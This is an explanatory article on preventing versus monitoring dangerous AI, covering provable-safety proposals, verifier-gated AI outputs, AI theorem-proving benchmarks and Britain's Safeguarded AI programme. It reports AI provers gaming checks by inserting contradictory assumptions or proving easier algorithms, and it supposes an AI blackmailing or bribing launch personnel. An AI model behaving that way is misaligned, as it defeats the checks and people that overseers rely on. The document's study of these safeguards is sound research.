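# Monitoring versus prevention as routes to governing powerful AI systems

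## What it means to prevent or to monitor dangerous AI

The two broad ways to keep powerful artificial intelligence from doing serious harm are prevention and monitoring. Prevention means making a harmful act impossible or unavailable beforehand, through design, hardware or prohibition. Monitoring means observing developers, chips, models or people so that someone can detect a harmful act and stop it. Monitoring people, rather than machines or companies, is usually called surveillance.

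Most proposals combine monitoring and prevention, and the dispute is largely about which to rely on more. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) takes about the strongest position in favor of prevention, arguing that only a mathematical proof of safety can guarantee human control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks.

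### Two dangers and four targets

An AI system can cause harm through misuse, when somebody uses it to hurt others, or by acting against the intentions of the people who built it. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) acknowledge that AGI could give overwhelming military or economic power to whoever controls it, but they concentrate on systems that turn harmful although their owners meant well. Their small-scale example is the 2010 stock market "flash crash", to which rapid automated trading contributed. The larger worry comes from an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that extra resources and continued existence help with almost any goal, so a capable system may seek both without being programmed to.

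A safeguard can work very well against accidents and still do nothing to stop deliberate misuse. A developer normally wants its own system to behave safely, so it will install a safeguard and leave it on. Someone intent on misuse will remove the safeguard or find a model that never had one.

Prevention and monitoring can each be aimed at four things.

| Target | Prevention | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
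| The model | Build it so that it cannot produce the harmful result | Watch its inputs, outputs and inner workings as it runs |
| The developer | Ban the dangerous work, or allow only one body to do it | Inspect laboratories and check what they use their chips for |
| The hardware | Make chips that cannot run unapproved programs | Collect signed records of what each chip is running |
| The public | Keep dangerous tools and materials out of reach | Look for people who are preparing an attack |

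Prevention and monitoring depend on each other more than a table can show. A ban achieves little if nobody can tell whether developers obey it, and monitoring has to detect a danger before the damage is done to be of much use. Biosecurity specialists use a similar division. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) gives prevention and detection a chapter each, and it puts the screening of orders for synthetic DNA under prevention, although screening requires a firm to examine every order.

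### Models, compute and open weights

A modern AI model is typically a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numerical settings called parameters or weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Tegmark and Omohundro trace the power of neural networks to this step. Because small changes in the parameters produce smooth changes in the error, the computer always has information about which way to adjust them, which it would lack if it were searching through all possible programs. After training, running the model just means applying the finished function to new inputs.

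Both activities consume compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. Engineers often count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a hundred trillion trillion operations) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Compute attracts regulators because it is physical. Software has no manufacturing bottleneck, but Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that progress in chips depends on a few expensive, centralised factories, which nobody could build in secret.

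The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. The developer can then neither refuse a user's request nor keep a record of it. Misuse of these models is harder to prevent and to trace, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes in summarising the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from November 2025, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models. Keeping weights private does not fully solve the problem, because they can leak. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, its weights were circulating within a week.

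### Proofs and the programs that check them

A formal proof is a chain of logical steps that a small, simple program, called a proof checker, can verify. Each step either is an assumption stated at the start or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Suppose every proof is a string of zeros and ones. There are 2^40 strings of length 40, or about 1.1 trillion, and a blind search may have to try most of them. If the theorem splits into two smaller claims with proofs of length 20 each, the search shrinks to 2^20 + 2^20 strings, or about 2.1 million. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to become good at finding proofs partly because a system that divides a problem sensibly avoids most of the search. Checking a proof requires no search. The checker for MetaMath, a public library of formal mathematics, is 300 lines of code, and its running time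 grows only in proportion to the length of the proof.

So nobody has to trust the author of a proof. A hostile AI could write one, and if the checker accepts it, the theorem still follows from its assumptions. Applied to software, the theorem might be that a program never touches memory outside its allotted area. A provably safe system is one with a formal proof that its behaviour meets a stated specification, under stated assumptions. (How to build one around a powerful AI is a longer matter.)

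The proof checker has to be very short so that people can read through it themselves and build trust in the rest of the system from there. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates why with an example from Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. Thompson described how to alter a compiler, the program that turns human-readable code into machine instructions, so that it would plant a secret entrance in Unix and reproduce the alteration in later copies of itself. The source code would show none of this, so it could have a flawless proof of correctness while the machine ran something else. A short checker doesn't protect against wrong assumptions, however, because, as Omohundro writes, "Theorems are only as good as the models they are based on."

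### One attack, four places to stop it

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate their proposal with a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. A terrorist group uses AI to design a dangerous virus, hires a laboratory to make it, and releases it over a populated area with AI-controlled drones. The scenario involves several parties, and prevention and monitoring would require different measures at each stage.

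The group first needs an AI design tool. A preventive tool would release a design only with a proof that it was safe for humans. The provider of a monitored tool would log requests, close suspicious accounts and alert the authorities. Current practice is far from either. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report of that name, cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. Among the highest-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source, so no provider can log requests to them.

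The tool has to run on hardware, perhaps in a data centre. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run only programs certified as safe, and they would bar factories from selling chips without this check. A monitoring regime would let the program run but require the data centre's operator to know who its customers are and keep verifiable records of what the chips did. Neither measure covers a group that runs a downloaded model on its own machines.

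DNA synthesis firms turn the design into a physical thing, and policy has moved furthest at this stage. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) recounts that screening in the United States began as a voluntary industry practice. Presidents and legislators have since taken it up. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter calling for a legal duty to screen. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it in June 2026, alongside leaders of American DNA manufacturers. On November 5 the White House issued a national screening policy, which comes fully into force in October 2027.

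That policy combines prevention, through refusals, with monitoring, through reports and records. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), explains that recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers, machines that print DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under tested conditions. Prevention and monitoring each cover a weakness in the other, since a refused buyer whom nobody reports can try the next supplier, and a report filed after delivery may come too late. But the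 policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening.

The last step in a biological attack is delivering the pathogen. To prevent delivery by drone, Tegmark and Omohundro propose drones that cannot take off without a proof of safety. Monitoring would mean tracking flights and, if that failed, watching for the first signs of an outbreak. Detecting an outbreak can still save many lives, but by then the pathogen has already been released.

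### Where the dispute came from

The argument predates powerful AI systems. Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, set off much of it with his magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of small groups, because these fields required knowledge rather than rare materials or large plants. Bostrom later developed a related worry into the "vulnerable world" hypothesis. Joy considered defensive shields but judged them unachievable or as dangerous as the threat. He instead proposed relinquishment, meaning that humanity should stop developing the most dangerous technologies. As precedent, he cited the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaties on biological and chemical weapons that followed.

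This was prevention in its purest form, and Joy saw that it would need verification "on an unprecedented scale", with real harm to privacy and trade secrets. Verification had been easier for nuclear weapons, Joy explained, because military and civilian uses were reasonably separable and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. On this account, verification gets harder as forbidden work comes to look more like permitted work. AI is hard to inspect for this reason, since a chip training a medical model and a chip training something dangerous look much alike from outside. Within months, the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that the technologies were coming whatever anyone decided, and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

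Omohundro treated prevention as an engineering problem rather than a matter of prohibition. The 2013 essay on mathematical proof proposed that early systems should provably run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down under specified conditions, and limit their own self-improvement so that the other constraints survived. A companion piece, *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013), proposed that each generation of limited, provably safe systems help design and verify a more capable one, much as a wooden frame holds up a stone arch until the arch can stand. Omohundro acknowledged in the same piece that somebody must also find the dangerous systems that other people build, which "suggests the need for pervasive surveillance", but hoped that intelligent machines could restrict this surveillance to precisely defined dangers and provably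 keep everything else private. Omohundro, who later coauthored the case for proof as the only path, had therefore already called for monitoring as well.

Sotala and Yampolskiy, whose survey first appeared as a technical report in 2013, compared the options and found none sufficient. They dismissed broad relinquishment because they knew of no general-purpose technology that humanity had given up for good. They called formal verification the only way to reach high confidence that a system is safe, but conceded that verifying something like respect for human values might prove impossible. They cautiously supported regulation, but said it would have to be global, since a single nation's refusal might lead to catastrophe. Enforcing it might take international mass surveillance, which they considered ethically problematic and politically unlikely. They thought the amount of surveillance needed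 would depend on how easily someone could develop AGI in secret, and they expected cutting-edge research to need investments large enough to notice. They also objected that several of the technical safeguards, though useful to a careful team, would not stop a careless one elsewhere.

More than a decade later, the disagreement is still about three questions. Can anyone prove that a powerful AI system is safe, and what would such a proof cover? Can outsiders check whether developers, data centres and individuals comply with the rules, without intruding on privacy more than a free society would accept? And how well would either route work against non-compliers, the actors who can build or use powerful AI and ignore the agreed rules, if one unscreened supplier or one unguarded model may be all they need?

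## How a proof of safety would work

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the powerful systems that people eventually deploy to be mostly ordinary software. They do not propose to prove anything about a large neural network directly, because they consider the inner workings of language models too messy. They would use neural networks at an earlier stage, to discover algorithms. Once a network has found a good algorithm, they argue, conventional code can run it on the same chips, probably just as fast.

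### From a trained network to proof-carrying code

First, an AI learns a task that no human knows how to program, as has already happened with translation and image generation. Humans then write a specification, with AI helping them notice what they left out. Next, an AI turns what the network learned into code and writes a formal proof that the code meets the specification. Finally, a small checker, which that AI had no part in making, accepts or rejects the proof.

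Turning a network's knowledge into code is the least certain step, and Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to do it. A language model could write the code itself, much as a physicist with a feel for falling objects can write down a law of gravity. Humans are the only species that does this well, so an AI might need human-level intelligence to do it, and they concede that by then it could be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could examine the first one's parameters to work out which algorithm it runs. This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability.

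Tegmark (2025) later conjectured, more hopefully, in *Provably Safe AI* that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge it can export as code. Tegmark remarked that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio discovered a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him for the code and verify it rather than put him on board to steer. The comparison illustrates the idea, but it is not evidence that a language model's general competence will fit into verifiable code.

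The finished product is proof-carrying code, software that can output, on demand, a formal proof that it meets a given specification. George Necula proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis, and it was first used to prove modest properties such as type safety (roughly, that a program never mistakes one kind of data for another). The recipient runs the checker before running the program and doesn't need to know anything about where the program came from. Tegmark and Omohundro think the approach can now cover much larger claims, because machine learning can find proofs too complex for people to construct. They would still begin with specifications that are easy to state formally, such as "Nobody can log in to this computer without valid credentials", rather than harder ones such as "Don't drive humanity extinct".

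### Why the proof can come from an untrusted AI

All this depends on proofs being easier to check than to find, and a small program shows where that difference comes from. Suppose the program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n by keeping a running total, and the specification requires the final total to equal n(n+1)/2. A tester can confirm this for particular values, such as n = 10 and n = 1,000, but cannot test every n because there are infinitely many.

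A proof covers every n at once, and for that it needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program goes round its loop. Here the invariant is that after i steps the total equals i(i+1)/2. The checker then has three small jobs:

- Before the loop starts, i and the total are both 0, and the formula also gives 0.
- If the formula holds after i steps, the next step adds i+1, and i(i+1)/2 + (i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)/2, so it still holds.
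- When the loop ends, i equals n, and the invariant has become the specification.

Each job takes a line of algebra. The hard part was thinking of the invariant. A program that keeps a large database balanced, or finds the shortest route through a network, can need an invariant that is long and hard to find. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) analyzed proofs that Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, had written about ordinary programs. The largest tenth of the theorems took up 48.5% of all proof steps, and they were mainly about loops, recursion and invariants. A checker never has to invent an invariant, which is why MetaMath's can be as short as 300 lines of code.

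Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety requires proof. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. They reason that, because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property with no proof can be violated in some way, and a capable enough adversary may find that way. This reasoning concerns a mathematical model of a system, and most objections to provable safety concern the differences between the model and the real system.

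### Contracts that a machine enforces

A proof about one program is of little use if the machine can run another. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want secure hardware to check compliance with a formal specification before any sensitive physical action. They call this a provable contract. It builds on the "smart contract", a blockchain program that carries out a transaction only when certain conditions hold, and applies the same idea to drones, factories, DNA synthesizers and AI chips. Before acting, the device might check a cryptographic signature or the proof that comes with a piece of code. A provable contract is supposed to make a breach physically impossible rather than deter it through fear of the courts, so it depends heavily on the hardware being secure.

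Rules also need to change sometimes, and whoever can change them has ultimate control. A provable meta-contract constrains how people create or modify other contracts. It could set a voting procedure for updates or require every contract to obey local law. At the top level, it might encode basic human values.

Controlling nuclear weapons is one possible use for provable contracts. Today, military personnel follow launch rules in classified manuals, and Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a powerful AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail them. The fewer people who hold launch authority, the more attractive a target each becomes. Giving that authority to an AI would be worse. A network of provable contracts would instead set exact conditions for each possible action, and many separate devices would enforce those conditions.

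For AI itself, Tegmark and Omohundro compare the result to drug regulation, under which a company must satisfy government experts that a medicine is safe before selling it. In their version, society agrees on the standards and hardware enforces them. Every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would be legally required to make it block code that lacks a valid proof. Mathematics can't create that legal requirement, so someone has to impose it on every provider.

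### Modelling the world the AI acts in

A proof that an AI won't hurt anyone has to cover the people it might hurt, unlike a proof that a program never accesses forbidden memory, which only has to cover the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, 2024) sets out a general architecture for proofs about harm to people.

The architecture has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows, with evidence that others can audit, that the system meets the specification within the world model. The AI can remain a black box as long as none of its outputs take effect until the verifier has approved them. This is easier than replacing the network with readable code. Dalrymple and colleagues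 point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing chess well, and a model of an AI's surroundings may likewise be simpler than the AI.

Ordinary testing also relies on a model of the world, but an unstated one. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But other drivers might learn that such cars are cautious and start cutting in front of them. An explicit world model would have to include an assumption about how other drivers behave, which a regulator could then challenge.

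In the formal version, a policy is a rule that takes everything the AI has seen and done so far and gives the probabilities of its next action. A world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification gives each pairing of policy and model a score between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that score, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues leave the range open. If the score is the probability of breaking the safety rules, the natural requirement is

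P(violation under model m) ≤ ε, for every m in M

where M is a stated set of world models and ε is the highest risk that society will accept, ideally a figure that people choose through collective deliberation.

The words "for every" cover uncertainty that nobody can credibly quantify. Human behaviour is the main example. A model that predicted people accurately would itself amount to an AGI, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things people might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to establish safety for each one.

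They also grade the possible versions of each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions sit unstated in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges go by intuition | Improvised tests |
| 2 | An AI that generates cause-and-effect models, which people test against known science | Plain language, which a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
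| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Test templates with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | Formal logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Parts that an AI writes and humans audit | Automated attacks that also exploit the system's internal states |
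| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | Testing that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, including full proof |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

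A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Level 9 is enough for a full proof, since people can trust a short checker without reading the proof. A single system can mix levels, for example with a very strict model of its sensors and a looser one of its effects on society.

Specifications get harder to write as the AI's job gets broader. Engineers routinely write them for controllers that must keep a drone away from obstacles, but a specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice requires someone to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event is harmful if it led to an outcome worse than some default level for that situation and a different event would have led to a better one. A driver who hits a pedestrian meets both conditions, since the pedestrian ends up worse off than people crossing the road normally do, and braking would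 have prevented the collision. Someone still has to set the default level, and the paper presents the definition only as a starting point.

### A gatekeeper's risk budget

A gatekeeper lets an AI's output take effect only if the verifier confirms a proof that the output is safe. Each output it allows would use up part of a limited allowance of risk, ε. Suppose an AI proposes adjustments to a power grid, ε is 1%, and the world model puts the chance of harm from any one adjustment at no more than 0.03%.

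The chance that at least one of n adjustments causes harm is at most n × 0.0003. This bound is 0.0099 for 33 adjustments, just inside the limit, and 0.0102 for 34, just over it. So the gatekeeper may approve 33 adjustments but must refuse the 34th.

If the true rate of harm is 0.001 per adjustment and the adjustments are independent, the real risk over those 33 is 1 − 0.999^33, or about 3.2%. That is more than three times the limit society agreed to. Every line of the proof is still valid, because the error is in the world model, which a proof checker doesn't check. With the right figure, the gatekeeper would have allowed only 10 adjustments.

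A wider set of models gives some protection. If M had included a model with a rate of 0.001, the proof would have had to hold under that model too, and the gatekeeper would have approved only 10 adjustments from the start. But adding more pessimistic models quickly limits what the gatekeeper can approve. If M also includes a model in which each adjustment carries a 2% risk, the gatekeeper can't approve any.

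Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how trust in a safety guarantee should decline over time. If the world model has at most a probability δ of being wrong at each step, then a system that is safe according to the model will be safe in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. With δ at 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. One remedy is to verify a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it is verified again. Another is to monitor the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and to hand control to a trustworthy backup when they appear. Some systems, such as a moving car's controller, need a backup because they can't safely switch off. This preventive architecture therefore needs monitoring to detect when its proofs have stopped applying.

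Omohundro gives a simpler example that involves no probabilities, a DNA synthesizer that makes only sequences on an approved list. The specification is that the machine prints a sequence only if the list contains it, and the proof concerns a short program that compares one string of letters with others. Only drawing up the list requires biology, but a researcher with a new, harmless sequence has to wait for someone to add it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more ambitious system, an AI "bioengineering agent" that could verify, for a given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a conservative limit. The researcher would not have to wait, but the system needs a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

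### What people have verified by hand

Engineers had formally verified working systems well before AI could help much. The best-known is seL4, a microkernel, whose developers published their verification in 2009. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that everything else on the computer depends on. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4 to show that humans can do such work, though only with "gargantuan effort".

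DARPA, the American defence research agency, tested verified software in its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) by putting verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles and having teams of hackers attack them. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, the components withstood sustained attack, even on a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence that a proof can keep intruders out of a small, well-defined piece of software. Ammann adds that the effort of proving has historically scaled poorly with system size, which limited how far anyone could take the method.

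### AI-written proofs since 2025

Three programming tools, Dafny, Verus and Lean, appear repeatedly in tests of whether AI can take over that work. In Dafny and Verus (which handles code in the language Rust), the programmer supplies hints and an automated solver tries to fill in the rest of the proof. In Lean, the author has to write the proof in much more detail but can state almost any mathematical claim.

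In "vericoding", humans write only the specification, and the AI produces both the program and the proof. Tegmark reported in November 2025 that AI models succeeded on 82% of vericoding tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving that an existing Dafny program meets its specification, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 12,504 specifications and tested off-the-shelf models on the 10,868 that passed quality checks. A typical task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers, each given as a string of zeros and ones, and to prove that the string it returns represents their sum. Models usually got five attempts and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The researchers also screened for cheating, such as the use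 of Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. When they read a random sample of the translated specifications, they found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy.

The tasks differed between languages, so the three percentages don't show how much harder Lean is than Dafny. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fixed this by setting the same 77 textbook algorithms in all three. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Zhao and colleagues concluded that many easy tasks had inflated the earlier scores.

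They also found programs that passed the verifier but weren't what was asked for. Gemini's verified share in Dafny was 55.8% before they excluded these. In some cases the model had added a contradictory assumption, from which any conclusion follows. In others it had proved a simpler algorithm than the one in the instructions, which the specification allowed.

By October 2026, AI systems had resolved nearly every task in several of these tests, meaning that they had proved either the given statement or its opposite. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around Anthropic's Fable 5, with no extra training. It resolved all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean, all 189 tasks in a Lean test called VERINA, and 597 of 600 in NTP4VC, a set of proof tasks from industrial software. On NTP4VC, it proved 588 statements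 and refuted nine. Progress since Zhao and colleagues' tests was very fast, though the scores aren't strictly comparable. *Eureka* (2026), which collects many such results, cautions that systems had different budgets and that some received a ready-made program while others had to write their own.

Some of the improvement came from letting models run Lean, read the error and try again, as a human prover does. In *Eureka*'s comparison, general-purpose models proved 10.6% to 19.6% of VERINA even with 128 attempts at each task, while every system that revised its work using Lean's feedback proved at least 84.7%. Better models also matter a great deal. Li and Wang gave successive versions of Claude the same tools and limit of 100 tool calls on 159 Rust programs translated into Lean. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 3.8% of the specifications and Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73%.

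Proofs are also getting cheaper. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports Lean proofs of every theorem in another public test, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each.

AI systems still leave much unproved on harder tests. Ganguly and colleagues generated thousands of new statements about competition-style programs, and their system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000, with half an hour for each. The rate was 66.7% on problems rated easy on the source website and 37.6% on those rated hard. In Li and Wang's test, Opus 5.5 proved only half of the larger programs. Li and Wang also replaced the rounded decimal numbers that real computers use with exact ones, so a program with a valid proof could still go wrong through rounding.

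Verification is moving into software that people use. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) applied AI provers to production cryptographic code in a project of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, and Lean checked every proof. Lean FRO (2026), which develops Lean, describes a project to verify the protocol and Rust code of the messaging service Signal. Its partners are Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation, with which Tegmark works.

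The clearest evidence of progress in automated proof comes from mathematics. Ganguly and colleagues' system also proved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American competition for undergraduates, and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Bursuc and colleagues, a leading system had proved just over half of PutnamBench by August 2025. The newer model's training data may have included informal solutions to some of the problems, but Lean checked every proof. When Tegmark and Omohundro published their scheme in 2023, they conceded that AI could not yet find the proofs it required, but predicted, largely correctly, that it soon would.

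But a competition problem comes with an exact statement of what to prove and doesn't require a model of the physical world. A developer who wants to prove an AI safe has to produce both that statement, called a specification, and a world model, and better theorem-proving helps much less with checking whether they are right. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specification and the world model as machines take over the proving, and wants better tools for humans to audit them.

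### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to build a gatekeeper has run into a different difficulty. ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. Its director was David Dalrymple, the Guaranteed Safe AI paper's first author. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme would show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

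Work began in mid-2024 in three strands. One built the mathematical tools, a second was to train specialised AI to use them, and the third applied them to real problems such as medicine supply chains.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand in November 2025, shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have found no team worth funding. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools. This looks like a good decision, given how quickly AI systems improved at Lean over the following year.

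ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet. The precedent was HACMS, whose former leader, Kathleen Fisher, was about to become ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple later moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

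ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, states that the applications strand had assumed AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and that ARIA now considers this assumption false. This matters for gatekeepers because a gatekeeper controls only the outputs that pass through it, and someone who can download an equally capable model has no reason to use the guarded one.

In a thesis published in May 2026, Ammann drops the political aim, at least for now. Ammann thinks timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and redirects the programme towards making society more resilient. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its latest funding call supported teams to build and verify security-critical components and other teams to attack them. This aim is narrower than controlling powerful AI, but it needs far less agreement. A water company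 can install a verified firewall without asking anyone else to comply, and if the proof and its assumptions are sound, the firewall will also stop attackers who never agreed to any rules.

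## What a safety proof leaves uncovered

A water company that installs a verified firewall needs the proof to cover only one piece of software. Tegmark and Omohundro make a much broader claim, arguing that proof is probably the only way to avoid existential risk from AI. They also suggest that rebuilding infrastructure around it could be worth trillions of dollars.

### Is proof the only path?

In "Provably Safe Systems" (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AGI may well find it.

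The first step is sound for a finite machine whose rules are all written down, and a toy example shows why without relying on Gödel. Take a counter that can hold the values 0 to 7. It starts at 0, adds 2 at each step, and returns to 0 after 6. The safety property is that it never shows 5. Following the machine gives 0, 2, 4, 6 and then 0 again, after which it can only repeat itself, so this list proves the property. If the counter had reached 5, the list would have contained the violation instead. A machine that takes inputs also has branches to follow, but only finitely many, so if no proof of a property exists, there must be a violation.

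A program with no limit on its memory can be safe even if the chosen axioms cannot prove it. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic whose proofs a machine can check leaves some true statements about whole numbers unproved. By his completeness theorem, each of these statements is false in some model (a mathematical structure that obeys the axioms), but that model contains extra "numbers" that no computer could reach by counting.

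Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a short program whose safety depends on an open problem. The program checks the even numbers greater than 2 one by one and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program would have passed every test so far.

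*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that alignment remains unverifiable even on finite hardware. It relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every logical statement, whether some finite structure makes it true. But the theorem places no limit on the structure's size. For one machine of known size, tracing its states can still settle the question in principle.

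Listing every value may take far too long in practice. With 64 bits, the counter passes through 2^63 values before repeating, and listing them at a billion a second would take about 292 years. A one-line proof also shows that the counter never reaches 5, because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number and 5 is odd. An engineer who missed this would have no proof, but the counter would be just as safe. So a property may hold even if nobody has *found* a proof of it, and the completeness theorem gives no reason to expect a violation.

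Some programs can't be checked much faster than they can be run. Suppose a checker is meant to give a correct verdict on every program that runs for up to an hour. Someone submits a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and waits for the verdict. The program then performs the forbidden action if the checker approves it, and does nothing if the checker rejects it. Any verdict that arrives comfortably within the hour is therefore wrong. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always gives a correct verdict must spend roughly the whole time limit on some programs, which is no faster than running them in isolation. A faster checker has to leave some programs undecided or make mistakes.

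Ordinary programs rarely cause this problem. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, and about 1.6% were unsafe. Excluding the few whose behaviour remained unresolved, watching each program for 128 steps caught every violation. But nobody had written these programs to fool a gatekeeper, and Tegmark and Omohundro worry about an adversary who would.

The last step, from a violation existing to someone finding it, also needs an extra assumption. A lock with a 128-bit key has an obvious violation, because an attacker might guess the key, but people use such locks anyway because this would take about 2^127 guesses on average. They rely on the violation being too hard to find, an assumption that is usually unproved and can turn out to be false.

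Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system might be safe without anyone checking a proof, but they reply that people would then have to act on beliefs and evidence, both of which a clever adversary can manipulate. This is a good reason to want a proof wherever one is available, but it doesn't show that every other safeguard will fail.

The impossibility results also don't stop people from proving particular programs safe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes this point against an earlier claim based on the halting problem (the impossibility of predicting, for every program, whether it will ever stop). Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Omohundro similarly replies to critics that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because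 they can design systems whose safety is provable. They have to plan for this from the start. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* (2026) warns that a correct formal model can still be very hard to prove anything about.

### When the proof is right and the system fails

Everything so far concerns mathematical objects, but a verified program has to run on a real computer. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes automated testing of a version of zlib, a data-compression library, that had been proved correct in Lean. The testing found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The proof covered only the library.

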